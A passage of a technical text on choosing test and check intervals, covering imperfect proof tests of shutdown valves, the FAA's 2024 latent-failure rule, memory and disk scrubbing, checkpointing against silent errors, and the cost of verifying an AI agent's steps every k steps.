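
No test interval can bring the figure below 0.0088, twice the value that the perfect-test formula gives for yearly tests. Tests every four months return the channel to level 2, but by a margin of only 1 per cent, far smaller than the likely error in λ or PTC. If the coverage were below 77 per cent, or the overhaul came later than 11.4 years, the blind spot alone would contribute more than 0.01, and no frequency of testing would restore level 2. Gabriel and colleagues give 15 to 20 years as typical for overhaul or replacement, and up to 40 years where the equipment lasts as long as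 the plant. With an overhaul at 15 years, the blind spot in this example would contribute 0.013.

Two other changes lower the total further. Overhauling every seven years lowers it to 0.0096. Keeping the original ten-year overhaul but improving the yearly test to 90 per cent coverage lowers it to 0.0083.

The average probability of failure also rises from year to year, which the ten-year figure does not show. In the first year it is 0.0044, the same as under a perfect test. Each test removes only the failures it can detect. The others accumulate, and the yearly average passes 0.01 in the fifth year and reaches 0.020 in the tenth. An operator who looks only at the test results will not notice the rise, because the tests detect about the same number of failures each year.

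If the test missed any given failure 20 per cent of the time, instead of never detecting a particular 20 per cent of failures, the mean delay would be three-quarters of an interval and PFDavg would be 0.0066, which is within level 2. Rausand and Lundteigen note that engineers define coverage both as the fraction of failures that a test can detect and as the probability of detecting a failure that is present. The formula with T requires the fraction.

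Coverage is hard to estimate. Gabriel and colleagues found that few manufacturers provide figures, particularly for valves, and that engineers often argue about the coverage of an ordinary valve test without an internal inspection or a leakage test. Rausand and Lundteigen used an offshore reliability database and expert judgement to divide the dangerous failures of a shutdown valve into 40 per cent that prevent it from closing, 40 per cent that delay it and 20 per cent that let it leak when closed. On this division, a test that closes the valve completely and times the movement, but does not measure leakage, could cover at most 80 per cent of dangerous failures.

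### Partial-stroke tests

An operator normally has to stop production to test a shutdown valve fully, and both the shutdown and the restart carry risks. A partial-stroke test moves the valve through only part of its travel, perhaps 15 per cent, and then returns it to its open position. This is enough to show whether the valve has stuck without disturbing the flow much.

Rausand and Lundteigen estimate the coverage of such a test by listing the ways in which a valve can fail. For each, they multiply its share of all dangerous failures by the chance that a small movement would reveal it:

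| Failure | Share of failures | Chance that a partial stroke reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to close | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Closes too slowly | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 65 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen then allow for misleading test equipment, such as a faulty position sensor. Their checklist gives a reliability of 0.89 in the example, which reduces the coverage to 58 per cent. The chances and the checklist weights are expert judgements, so the result is an estimate rather than a measurement.

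The formula for imperfect tests applies again, with partial strokes as the proof test and full strokes as the overhaul. If λ is 0.000001 per hour and we assume for now that full strokes are perfect, adding a partial stroke every two months to a yearly full stroke lowers PFDavg from 0.0044 to 0.0023. Alternatively, the operator can keep PFDavg at 0.0044 and extend the interval between full strokes to a little over two years, which avoids a shutdown every other year.

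These gains shrink if the full stroke also misses some failures. Gabriel and colleagues provide formulas that combine partial tests, regular tests and overhauls. If the tests cover 58 per cent of failures every two months, 80 per cent every year and all of them every ten years, the three contributions are 0.0004, 0.0010 and 0.0088, for a total of 0.0102. Without partial strokes, the total is 0.0123. Six additional tests a year reduce the total less than overhauling every seven years instead of every ten would, because a partial stroke mostly finds failures that the yearly test would have found anyway.

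Frequent small movements can stop the seals from sticking, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that they also wear out components such as the solenoids that control the valve. The additional equipment can also fail. If its timer does not reset, for instance, the valve may close completely and shut down production by accident. And if the operator does fewer full strokes because of the partial ones, the failures that only a full stroke tests for may become more common.

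### Staggered tests

When there are two channels, the operator can test both together or stagger the tests. With yearly tests, for example, a technician can test one valve in January and the other in July, so that their periods of highest risk don't coincide.

When two channels are tested half an interval apart, one has gone untested for a time t and the other for t + τ/2. Averaging λ²t(t + τ/2) over t from 0 to τ/2 gives 5λ²τ²/24, compared with λ²τ²/3 when both are tested at the same time. Staggering therefore gives a 37.5 per cent reduction without additional tests.

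Staggering helps more with shared failures, since a test of either valve can reveal them. The average wait for the next test falls to τ/4, which halves the common-cause term to βλτ/4. In the calculations by Contini and colleagues with a β of 10 per cent, staggering lowers PFDavg from 0.00123 to 0.00064, which restores the pair to level 3. This result assumes that a technician who finds one valve stuck checks the other at once. If the technician repairs the first valve and leaves the second until its own test in six months, much of the benefit disappears.

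IEC 61508 gives no advice on staggering tests, although Contini and colleagues infer from its formulas that it assumes simultaneous tests. Staggering does little about faults that the tests cannot detect. Without common-cause failures, they calculate that the gain from staggering falls from 38 per cent with perfect tests to 16 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 5 per cent at 70 per cent coverage.

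### When testing does harm

According to the formulas so far, more tests always make a channel safer. They omit the damage that tests can do.

The simplest harm is downtime. If each test takes the channel out of service for d hours while the plant keeps running, PFDavg becomes

λτ/2 + d/τ

which, by the square-root rule with hours in place of money, is lowest when τ = √(2d/λ). For a λ of 0.000001 per hour and tests that take eight hours, the best interval is 4,000 hours and the lowest possible figure is 0.004. Yearly tests give 0.0053. Monthly tests give 0.0113, which is worse than yearly tests and puts the channel in level 1. The downtime does not count if the plant is shut down during the test, because there is then nothing to protect.

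A technician may also leave the channel disabled after a test by forgetting to reconnect a wire or reopen an isolating valve. Green and Bell advise reviewers of failed tests to look for these mistakes. If this happens after a proportion h of tests and stays hidden until the next test, the channel is out of action for that proportion of intervals, which adds about h to PFDavg however long the interval is. With shorter intervals, each mistake lasts less time, but mistakes are proportionally more frequent. If h is 1 per cent, these mistakes alone use up the entire allowance for level 2. Reducing their contribution requires reducing h, for example by having a second person confirm that the channel is back in service.

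The calculation often omits this term because nobody has a reliable value for h. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, treats numerical estimates of maintenance errors as not currently feasible. It still allows longer intervals where frequent checks would require invasive work on the flight line, because such work makes incorrect maintenance more likely.

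Zhang and colleagues note that a full stroke can damage a valve's seat, the surface against which it closes. Suppose that each stroke raises the failure rate by a small amount δ, and that this wear accumulates until the valve is overhauled, at intervals of T. If the next test can find the resulting failures, they add δT/4 to the valve's average unavailability. This amount does not depend on the test interval, because halving the interval doubles the wear but halves the time that each failure remains undetected.

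If the test cannot find failures caused by wear, such as leakage that nobody measures, they remain until the overhaul and add δT²/(6τ) to PFDavg, a term that grows as tests become more frequent. With a λ of 0.000001 per hour for other failures, an overhaul every ten years and a δ of one-hundredth of λ, the best test interval is about seven months. Monthly tests would give a PFDavg of 0.018, three times the figure for yearly tests. Wear is therefore a strong reason to test less often when it causes failures that the test cannot find.

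A test can also reveal wear before it becomes a failure. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a valve should close in 12 seconds and counts as failed above 15. A valve that takes between 14 and 15 seconds still works, but it has deteriorated enough to justify maintenance. They use such measurements to reschedule the next test, because they doubt that mechanical parts have a constant failure rate and because PFDavg changes from one interval to the next as the valve ages. However, their model assumes that the tests find everything and add no wear.

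### The 2024 rule on latent failures in large aeroplanes

Aviation regulators also set ceilings, but they do not rely on an average alone. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September that year, revised the US design requirements for large aeroplanes. The FAA explained that the previous regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane in which a latent failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophic accident.

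The new paragraph, 14 CFR 25.1309(b)(5), deals with pairs of failures that together produce a catastrophic condition, where one or the other could stay hidden beyond a single flight. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. For each such condition, the manufacturer must show that:

- it is impractical to provide additional fault tolerance;
- given any single latent failure, the remaining average probability of the catastrophe, from all subsequent active failures, is "remote";
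- the probabilities of the latent failures that combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The FAA's guidance puts "remote" at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. These conditions add to the older requirement that a catastrophic condition must not result from a single failure and must be "extremely improbable", which the guidance puts at about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

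The older requirement was not enough. Suppose, for example, that a backup system has a hidden failure on one flight in ten, and that the main system fails once in 100 million hours. The probability of losing both is 1 in a billion per hour, which is low enough on average. But a tenth of flights take off without a working backup, and the limit of 1/1000 rules this out. The "remote" condition excludes the opposite arrangement, in which an unreliable main system depends on a backup that almost never fails.

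The three numerical limits must all be met at once. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the remaining risk must be no more than about 1 in a million per flight hour for the combination to meet the limit of 1 in a billion. If the remaining risk is at the limit of "remote", 1 in 100,000, the latent failure can have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

The limit and the failure rate, λ, determine the longest allowed interval between checks, τ. In its general guidance on latent failures, the FAA multiplies the failure rate by the whole exposure time. This gives the probability at the end of the interval, λτ, rather than the average, λτ/2. With a λ of 0.000001 per flight hour, a limit of 1/1000 therefore allows 1,000 flight hours between checks, or 100 days for an aeroplane that flies ten hours a day. A limit of 1/1000 on the average, PFDavg, would allow 2,000 hours.

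The FAA first proposed applying the limit of 1/1000 to every significant latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, unless the manufacturer proved this impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include failures that are dangerous only in combination with several others. The final rule makes the limit binding only for the two-failure combinations, which brings it close to the rule that European regulators adopted in 2020. The manufacturer must eliminate other significant latent failures as far as practical or keep them latent for as short a time as possible. This duty does not apply if the system would meet the main safety requirements even with the latent failure present.

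The FAA's guidance is stricter about shared causes than a beta-factor model. A set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer therefore cannot compensate for a weakness shared by two channels by shortening the inspection interval.

Where the safety assessment does depend on a scheduled check, the manufacturer must include the check in the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations, which makes the interval mandatory. The FAA regards such checks as a last resort. It prefers continuous monitoring wherever this is practical and reliable, then automatic tests at power-up or checks by the pilots before the first flight of the day, and only then maintenance tasks at long intervals.

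## Theory: scrubbing memory and disks before errors pile up

The FAA's limit of 1/1000 applies to a hidden failure that becomes catastrophic only in combination with another failure. Computer memory has the same problem on a much larger scale. A server holds billions of words of data, and its hardware can repair a word with one wrong bit but not a word with two. Scrubbing removes single errors before a second can occur in the same word. The required scrubbing frequency depends on how soon two errors are likely to occur in one word.

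### How a code corrects one wrong bit and detects two

The usual way to choose the extra bits of an error-correcting code, known as check bits, goes back to Richard Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), and a small version shows how it works. Eight stored bits hold four bits of data. Number the first seven positions from 1 to 7. The hardware sets the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

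- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even.

If bit 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 become odd, while group 1 stays even. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the wrong bit, so the hardware flips bit 6 back. If bits 3 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 4 become odd, which would point to bit 5. But a single flip would make the number of 1s in the whole word odd, and it is still even, so the hardware reports a double error and leaves bit 5 alone. It cannot repair the word, because other pairs of flips, such as bits 1 and 4, produce the same pattern.

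Server memory commonly uses this scheme with 64 data bits and 8 check bits. A double error destroys the data unless there is another copy, and it usually forces the program or the whole machine to stop.

### One scrub cycle

When a program reads a word with one wrong bit, the hardware corrects the copy it delivers. Li, Nelson and Wirthlin (2012) point out in *Reliability Models for SEC/DED Memory with Scrubbing in FPGA-based Designs* that the stored word remains wrong. A program can therefore read the word thousands of times without removing the error.

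A scrubber reads a word and its check bits and recomputes the groups. If every group is even, it moves on. If one bit is wrong, it writes the corrected word back to the same address. It can report a double error but not correct it, which is still useful if no program is using the damaged area. Jose (2025) explains in *Scrub Control*, part of the Linux documentation, that the system can then isolate the area so that programs don't receive it. After the last address, the scrubber starts again at the first, and the interval τ is the time one full pass takes.

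WikiChip's *Memory Scrubbing* distinguishes patrol scrubbing, in which the system checks memory in the background, from demand scrubbing, in which it checks a word when a program requests it. If the system also writes the correction back, demand scrubbing clears errors from frequently read parts of memory with little extra work, but it misses words that no program reads. Writing new data also removes an error, because the new contents and check bits replace the old ones.

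### What operators can set

Since version 6.15, released in 2025, Linux has had a common set of controls for different kinds of scrubbing hardware. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), an operator can turn background scrubbing on or off and set how many seconds a full pass takes, within the device's limits, if the hardware allows it. The operator can also scrub a region immediately by entering its address and size. Linux calls this "on-demand scrubbing", which is different from demand scrubbing, where a program triggers the scrub by reading its data.

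Hardware does not always offer all of these choices. In Jose's comparison, the operator can set the length of a patrol pass in hours for memory attached through Compute Express Link, a standard for connecting memory and other devices to processors. DDR5 chips, a newer type of memory, can scrub themselves internally. The operator can change how these chips count and report errors but not how fast they scrub.

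Jose gives two main reasons to scrub faster: a device has shown unexpectedly many errors, or a particular set of data needs more protection. The documentation recommends no interval and treats the choice as a policy decision that balances reliability against performance.

### How long until two errors meet

Suppose that a memory has M words and that errors hit each word independently at a constant rate λ. The chance that a given word has taken two hits by time t is about (λt)²/2, provided that λt is small. Across the whole memory, the expected number of words with two hits is Mλ²t²/2, and the chance that there are none yet is e^(−Mλ²t²/2). The mean time to the first double error is the area under that curve:

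mean time without scrubbing ≈ ∫₀^∞ e^(−Mλ²t²/2) dt = √(π/(2M))/λ

With a scrub every τ hours, each word starts every interval without errors. The chance of a double error somewhere in the memory during one interval is about Mλ²τ²/2, so 2/(Mλ²τ²) intervals pass on average before one occurs. Each lasts τ hours, which gives

mean time with scrubbing ≈ 2/(Mλ²τ)

Halving τ quarters the chance of a double error in each interval but doubles the number of intervals, so the mean time doubles.

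If a memory has 2³¹ words (16 gigabytes at 8 bytes per word) and λ is 10⁻¹² hits per word per hour, a single error arises somewhere in it about every 19 days.

| Scrub interval | Mean time to the first double error (hours) | In years |
|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 3,100 |
| 1 year | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 12 million |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10¹² | 150 million |
| 1 day | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 4.4 billion |
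| 1 hour | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 110 billion |

Without scrubbing, about 58,000 single errors occur, on average, before two fall in the same word of a two-billion-word memory. The same arithmetic explains why it takes about 25 people, on average, before two share a birthday. Scrubbing works because it keeps the number of uncorrected single errors close to zero. Even a yearly pass makes the mean time until two errors share a word almost 4,000 times longer.

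That does not make scrubbing worthwhile in this example, because a server is used for far less than 3,100 years. Over five years, the chance of a double error in the unscrubbed memory is about 1 in 500,000.

Radiation flips many more bits in spacecraft. Li, Nelson and Wirthlin study programmable chips of a kind used there, and one of their calculations assumes 1.97 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per second. At that rate, a memory of a million 72-bit words would have its first double error after about ten days without scrubbing. Scrubbing every hour would extend this to nearly nine years, and scrubbing every minute would extend it to more than 500 years.

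### The cheapest interval

The square-root rule carries over to memory with one change. If a pass over the memory costs c and a double error costs D, the cost per hour is c/τ + DMλ²τ/2, which is lowest when

τ = √(2c/(DM))/λ

Suppose that a pass costs 0.01 and a double error costs 10,000. The best interval for the 16-gigabyte memory is then about three and a half years. If errors were a thousand times as frequent, it would be about 31 hours.

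The interval here is proportional to 1/λ, rather than 1/√λ as in the rule for a single unit, because a double error needs two hits. A mistake about λ therefore raises the cost more. If the true rate is four times what the operator believes, the chosen interval is four times the optimum instead of twice, and the cost is 113 per cent above the minimum instead of 25 per cent. The size of the memory does not affect the best interval, because twice as many words produce twice as many double errors but also make each pass cost about twice as much.

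All of this assumes that hits are independent. A single particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so designers try to assign neighbouring bits to different words so that each word takes only one hit. Suppose that one hit in a million still damages two bits of the same word. Scrubbing cannot prevent these double errors because both bits flip at once, and in the example they occur every 53,000 years on average. A daily scrub then lengthens the mean time to a double error from about 3,000 years to 53,000 instead of 4.4 billion, and more frequent scrubbing adds almost nothing. The common-cause term similarly limits the benefit of testing duplicate valves, although more frequent tests do shorten the time a shared failure lasts. Field records are needed to determine how often real memory errors cluster.

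### Whether caches need scrubbing

A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds recently used data. In *Cache Scrubbing in Microprocessors* (2004), Mukherjee, Emer and colleagues calculated the mean time until two separate particle strikes damage the same word, with and without scrubbing at a fixed interval. They concluded that, at the error rates of the time, only very large caches, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, needed scrubbing to keep such double errors tolerably rare.

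Without scrubbing, the mean time to the first double error is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of words. A 32-megabyte cache has 1/512 as many words as a 16-gigabyte memory, so at the same λ its mean time is about 23 times as long. With a λ of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the mean time is 700 years for the cache and 31 years for the memory. However, the conclusion depends on the hardware of 2004, and some server processors now have caches in the size range where Mukherjee and colleagues thought scrubbing necessary.

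Programs also clean a cache as they use it. *Reliability of Scrubbing Recovery Techniques for Memory Systems* (Saleh, Serrano and Patel, 1990) had already compared scrubbing at fixed times with scrubbing at random times, building on Saleh's 1984 thesis, *Transient Error Recovery Techniques for Pipelines and Memory Systems*. Random times model a system that checks each word when a program uses it. As Li, Nelson and Wirthlin restate the results, fixed intervals give the mean time of 2/(Mλ²τ) derived above, while random intervals with the same average length give half that.

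When scrubs are random, like random inspections of the taxpayer, an error waits twice as long on average as it would with evenly spaced scrubs, because it is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. The longer wait gives a second hit more time to arrive before the first is corrected.

Saleh, Serrano and Patel also assumed that programs use all words about equally often. Li, Nelson and Wirthlin consider this unrealistic for the chips they study, where a program may rewrite one area constantly and write a lookup table only once. They give each word its own write rate, μ, and count only writes as repairs. A word then contributes about λ²/μ to the rate of double errors, so rarely written words account for most of the total. In one of their calculations, 100 words that are all rewritten often have a mean time to failure of 10^8.2 years. If programs write 10 of those words ten thousand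 times less often, the mean time to failure drops a thousandfold, to 10^5.2 years.

The average rate of use is therefore a poor guide to whether a memory needs scheduled scrubbing. A lookup table needs it, but a queue that programs continually refill may not. Li, Nelson and Wirthlin add that designers who ignore the effect of ordinary writes may waste power by scrubbing more than necessary.

### When the second failure is a whole disk

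Disks store data in sectors, small blocks that the drive reads as a unit. A sector can become unreadable without any sign until something tries to read it. Many storage systems protect against this with RAID-5, which spreads data and parity blocks over several disks. If one block is missing, the system can reconstruct it from the corresponding blocks on the other disks. An unreadable sector is then harmless as long as all the other disks work.

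When a disk fails completely, the system has to rebuild its contents from the surviving disks. There is no redundancy left, so a single unreadable sector on any of them means lost data. Because this kind of loss involves both a disk failure and a sector error, the model needs the rates of both.

*A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing* (Oprea and Juels, 2010) introduced a measure of this exposure called Mean Latent Error Time, or MLET. Despite its name, MLET is a proportion, the average share of a disk's operating time during which it has at least one undetected sector error. MLET is to a disk what PFDavg is to a valve, with the failure of another disk as the demand. Suppose an array has eight disks, each with a 3 per cent chance of failing in a year and an MLET of 0.001. The array has an average of 0.24 disk failures a year, and at each failure the chance that one of the other seven disks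 has a latent error is about 0.007. The array therefore loses data about once in 600 years, and halving MLET doubles that time.

### Why a staggered order can find errors sooner

Most scrubbers read a disk from the first sector to the last. Oprea and Juels propose dividing the disk into regions, and each region into segments. The scrubber reads the first segment of every region, then the second segment of every region, and so on until it has read the whole disk. When it finds an error, it immediately scrubs the surrounding region.

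Sector errors tend to occur in clusters, and staggered scrubbing takes advantage of this. Oprea and Juels use regions of 128 megabytes, each divided into 128 segments of 1 megabyte. If a full pass takes two weeks, a front-to-back scrub visits each region once in that time and finds a new cluster after a week on average. A staggered scrub returns to each region about every two and a half hours, reading a different segment each time. If the cluster has damaged every segment in the region, the scrub finds it after little more than an hour on average.

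The gain is smaller for more realistic clusters. With three damaged segments scattered at random through the region, the staggered scrub's average wait is about three and a half days, half that of the front-to-back scrub. If the three are adjacent, the staggered scrub reads them in consecutive rounds and finds the first only about 3 per cent sooner. For a single damaged segment, the order makes no difference.

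Oprea and Juels tested the idea by simulating 100,000 disks for up to two years, using a model of sector errors reconstructed from a large field study's published graphs. Staggering lowered MLET by around 10 per cent compared with the best front-to-back scrub at a constant rate. Scrubbing slowly at first and much faster after finding an error lowered it by another 2 to 15 per cent, depending on the disk. They also mention a separate test on real failure data in which staggering shortened the average time to detection by up to 40 per cent.

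Their headline result is that the best strategies reduced MLET by a factor of between 2 and 20 compared with common schedules such as a weekly or monthly scrub. But the gain over the best constant-rate scrub never exceeded 30 per cent, so most of the improvement must come from choosing a suitable rate for the disk rather than from the order of reading.

### Wear, bandwidth and energy

The suitable rate varies so much because reading may itself damage a disk. Oprea and Juels assume that errors arise with use as well as with age, and that scrubbing counts as use. For simulated disks of 500 gigabytes, the best constant rate depended on how much wear reading caused:

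| Errors caused by use | Best constant rate (gigabytes per hour) | Time for a full pass |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.5 | 42 days |
| Medium | 6 | 3.5 days |
| Few | 20, the fastest allowed | 25 hours |

In the simplest model, wear from scrubbing does not change the best interval, just as wear from testing does not change it for a valve if later tests can detect the damage. In the simulation, wear does change the best interval, probably because one error triggers others over the following weeks. Each error caused by scrubbing therefore exposes the disk for a period that even very fast scrubbing cannot eliminate. The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about wear, and Oprea and Juels acknowledge that it is highly sensitive to figures that manufacturers do not always publish.

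Scrubbing also competes with ordinary work. The demand on memory is small, since scrubbing 16 gigabytes daily takes an average of about 200 kilobytes per second. Disks are slower, and a request that arrives during a scrub has to wait. In *Practical Scrubbing*, Amvrosiadis, Oprea and Schroeder (2012) built a scrubber for Linux and ran it beside a simple workload. When the scrubber sent requests one after another at normal priority, it left the workload little access to the disk. Pausing for 16 milliseconds between 64-kilobyte requests prevented this but limited the scrubber to 3.9 megabytes per second, or about 21 hours for a 300-gigabyte drive. They did better by waiting for the disk to become idle and choosing a request size to suit the workload. This approach scrubbed six times as fast as the standard Linux scheduler and slowed other work far less.

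Staggered scrubbing moves the disk's reading head more often, and Amvrosiadis and colleagues report that fear of this kept operators from using it. Oprea and Juels measured an overhead of only 2 per cent with 1-megabyte segments, but found that requests of 32 or 64 kilobytes made staggered reading five to eight times slower. Amvrosiadis and colleagues found that staggered scrubbing was at least as fast as sequential scrubbing, even with 64-kilobyte requests, once the disk had more than 128 regions. The results probably differ because Oprea and Juels timed ordinary reads, which are faster in sequence because the drive fetches data ahead. Amvrosiadis and colleagues used a verification command that is supposed to check the disk's surface without fetching ahead.

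That command did not always check the disk surface. On two popular drives with the ATA interface, common in desktop computers, a small verification took about 8 milliseconds with the drive's cache off, roughly one turn of the disk, and a fraction of a millisecond with the cache on. Amvrosiadis and colleagues concluded that these drives were checking the copy in the cache instead of the surface. A scrubber that relies on such a command can report an unreadable sector as sound, and running the scrubber more often does not help.

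## Theory: verifying work that can be rolled back

A scrubber can repair a bad sector because other disks hold enough data to reconstruct it. A long computation usually has no second copy of its results, so the computer has to recompute any that are wrong. Checkpointing and rollback limit the recomputation to the work done since a saved state. The operator therefore has to decide how often to save as well as how often to check.

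### Saving a computation that may crash

A crash is the easiest error to recover from, because the program stops at once and the last checkpoint is sound. J. W. Young gave the standard rule for this case in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). Suppose that a save takes s hours and that crashes occur at a constant rate λ. With a save every τ hours, saving takes up a share s/τ of the time. A crash destroys τ/2 hours of work on average, so crashes take up a further share λτ/2. This is the cost formula for a single hidden failure, with lost time in place of money, and the best interval has the same form:

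τ = √(2s/λ)

J. T. Daly's 2006 refinement replaces 1/λ, the mean time between crashes, with 1/λ + R, where R is the time the machine needs to reload a checkpoint. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Aupy, Benoit and colleagues consider a machine with 100,000 components that each fail once in 100 years, so a component fails every 8.8 hours on average. If saving and reloading each take ten minutes, Young's rule gives an interval of about 102 minutes, and Daly's refinement adds one minute.

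### When the newest checkpoint is already corrupt

Fasi, Langou and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* why this procedure fails for silent errors, the usual name for latent errors in computing. A flipped bit or a wrong sum does not stop the program, which may save the wrong state several times before anyone notices. Returning to the newest checkpoint then restores the error. To recover from an older checkpoint, the operator must still have one from before the error and be able to identify it.

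Aupy and colleagues first suppose that the operator can tell which saves predate an error, and that each error becomes apparent on its own after a random delay. They show that Young's interval between saves is still the best, contrary to an earlier analysis by Lu, Zheng and Chien, which concluded that longer delays call for longer intervals. After each error, the program loses the work done during the delay, however often it saves, so the delay increases the total time lost without changing the best interval.

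However, the delay does affect how many checkpoints to keep. With only the last three in storage, an error that stays hidden for more than about three intervals has corrupted all of them, and the program must start again from the beginning. For exponentially distributed delays with a mean of d, the chance that a given error does this is at most e^(−2τ/d), or e^(−(m−1)τ/d) with m checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues worked out the risk for ten days of work on the machine described above, with three checkpoints and a mean delay of about 18 minutes:

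| | A save takes 10 minutes | A save takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval, ignoring the risk | about 100 minutes | under 35 minutes |
| Risk of having no sound checkpoint | 1 in 2,617 | about 1 in 2 |
| Machine time lost | 23% | 10% |
| Interval that lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000 | 133 minutes | 111 minutes |
| Machine time lost at that interval | 24% | 15% |

When saving is faster, the best interval is shorter, so three checkpoints cover less of the past and the risk is much higher. The operator can reduce the risk by saving less often, as in the table, or by keeping more checkpoints. By the same formula, keeping eight checkpoints would bring the risk below 1 in 10,000 at the shorter interval, without the extra time lost by saving less often.

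### Checking more or less often than saving

In practice, the operator seldom knows when a silent error arose. Aupy and colleagues therefore turn to a model in which only a deliberate check reveals errors, and the program always runs one just before certain checkpoints. If the check is reliable, those checkpoints contain no silent errors, and the program never has to roll back further than the latest of them.

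When checks are cheap, it makes sense to run several for each save. Suppose that the program runs j evenly spaced checks between one save and the next, including one just before the save. If there is an error, the first check after it stops the run, and the program repeats everything since the last save. Averaged over the possible positions of the error, the repeated work is a fraction (j + 1)/(2j) of the interval between saves. That is the whole interval with one check, three-quarters with two and 60 per cent with five. If a check takes v hours, weighing this benefit against the cost of the checks gives, to a first approximation,

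j = √(s/v)

If a save takes ten minutes and a check takes 20 seconds, j is between five and six. Fasi and colleagues derive the expected time for any combination, assuming that saves, checks and recoveries are free of errors. By their formula, an hour of useful work on the machine that fails every 8.8 hours takes at least 1.31 hours with one check per save. With five checks per save, the minimum is 1.26 hours, reached by checking about every 19 minutes and saving about every 94.

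The opposite arrangement makes several saves for each check. When a check fails, the program has to go back through the unverified checkpoints, checking each until it finds a sound one. Aupy and colleagues found this arrangement useful only if saving is much faster than checking. When a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, the best arrangement was a check at every third save, and even then the gain was small.

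A program doesn't need to roll back if it can correct the error itself, as memory hardware does with a single flipped bit. Fasi and colleagues add checksums to the matrix calculations in a common method for solving equations, which lets the program correct one error per round of the calculation. If errors arrive at an average of 0.05 per round, 4.9 per cent of rounds contain at least one error but only 0.12 per cent contain two or more. The program therefore rolls back about forty times less often and can also save its state less frequently.

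### Checking an agent's steps

Each step of an AI agent's work builds on earlier ones, so the steps form a chain. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive how much work it takes to check such a chain every k steps. Each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and an error invalidates everything after it. A check takes as much work as c steps. It always shows correctly whether the segment since the last check contains an error, but not where. If there is an error, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the whole segment.

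All k steps of a segment are correct with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the agent needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + c, and a task of n steps has n/k segments. The expected cost is therefore

cost = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

For a task of 200 steps with ε = 0.01 and c = 4, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | Average attempts per segment | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|
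| 1 | 1.01 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 379 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 310 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 293 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 357 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 568 |
| 200 | 7.46 | 1,523 |

The checks account for about 800 of the 1,010 when there is one after every step. With a single check at the end, only 13 per cent of attempts succeed, so the agent does the whole task more than seven times on average.

To find the best interval, let β = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare. The cost per step is then (1 + c/k)e^(βk). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives k(k + c) = c/β, and therefore

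k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

In the example, this is 18 steps. If checks take little effort and errors are rare, the formula reduces to k = √(c/ε), which gives 20. The difference is unimportant because any interval from 15 to 25 steps keeps the total effort within 2 per cent of the minimum.

Much longer intervals add far more work, because the average number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the segment. An operator who underestimates ε will choose too long an interval. If the true error rate is 0.04 and the operator checks every 20 steps, the expected total work is 543, 31 per cent more than with the best interval of 8 steps.

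Short tasks may need no intermediate check. At an error rate of 0.01 per step, a 30-step task takes the equivalent of 46 steps on average with one check at the end, and 44 with a second check halfway. At an error rate of 0.05, it takes 158 with only the final check and 68 with a check every six steps.

### Why the crash rule gives a longer interval

If c replaced the time a save takes and ε replaced the crash rate, Young's rule would give k = √(2c/ε), or 28 steps. The extra factor of √2 comes from how much work each error destroys.

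A program that crashes stops immediately and loses only the work since the last save, which is half an interval on average. An agent with a silent error carries on until the next check. It then loses the whole interval, because the steps after the error rest on a false result and the check does not show which earlier steps were sound. Doubling the loss per error shortens the best interval by a factor of √2. Using the crash rule by mistake would mean checking every 28 steps here, which is only about 3 per cent worse than the optimum.

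If a check locates the error, the steps before it can be kept. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing images. Most of them read the record from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. Redoing only those later steps halves the repeated work on average, so if finding the error takes no time, the best interval is √(2c/ε). But if a person takes as long to read a step as the agent takes to perform it, reading half the segment takes as much time as keeping the earlier steps saves, and the best interval is again √(c/ε).

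### Checks that cost more for longer segments

The formula for k holds only if a check takes the same time however many steps it covers. This may be nearly true of running a fixed set of tests on a finished program, but it isn't true of reading a record of everything the agent did, which takes twice as long for twice as many steps.

Suppose that a check costs v for each step it covers, and nothing else. A segment then costs k + vk per attempt, and the cost of the whole task is

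cost = n(1 + v)(1 − ε)^(−k)

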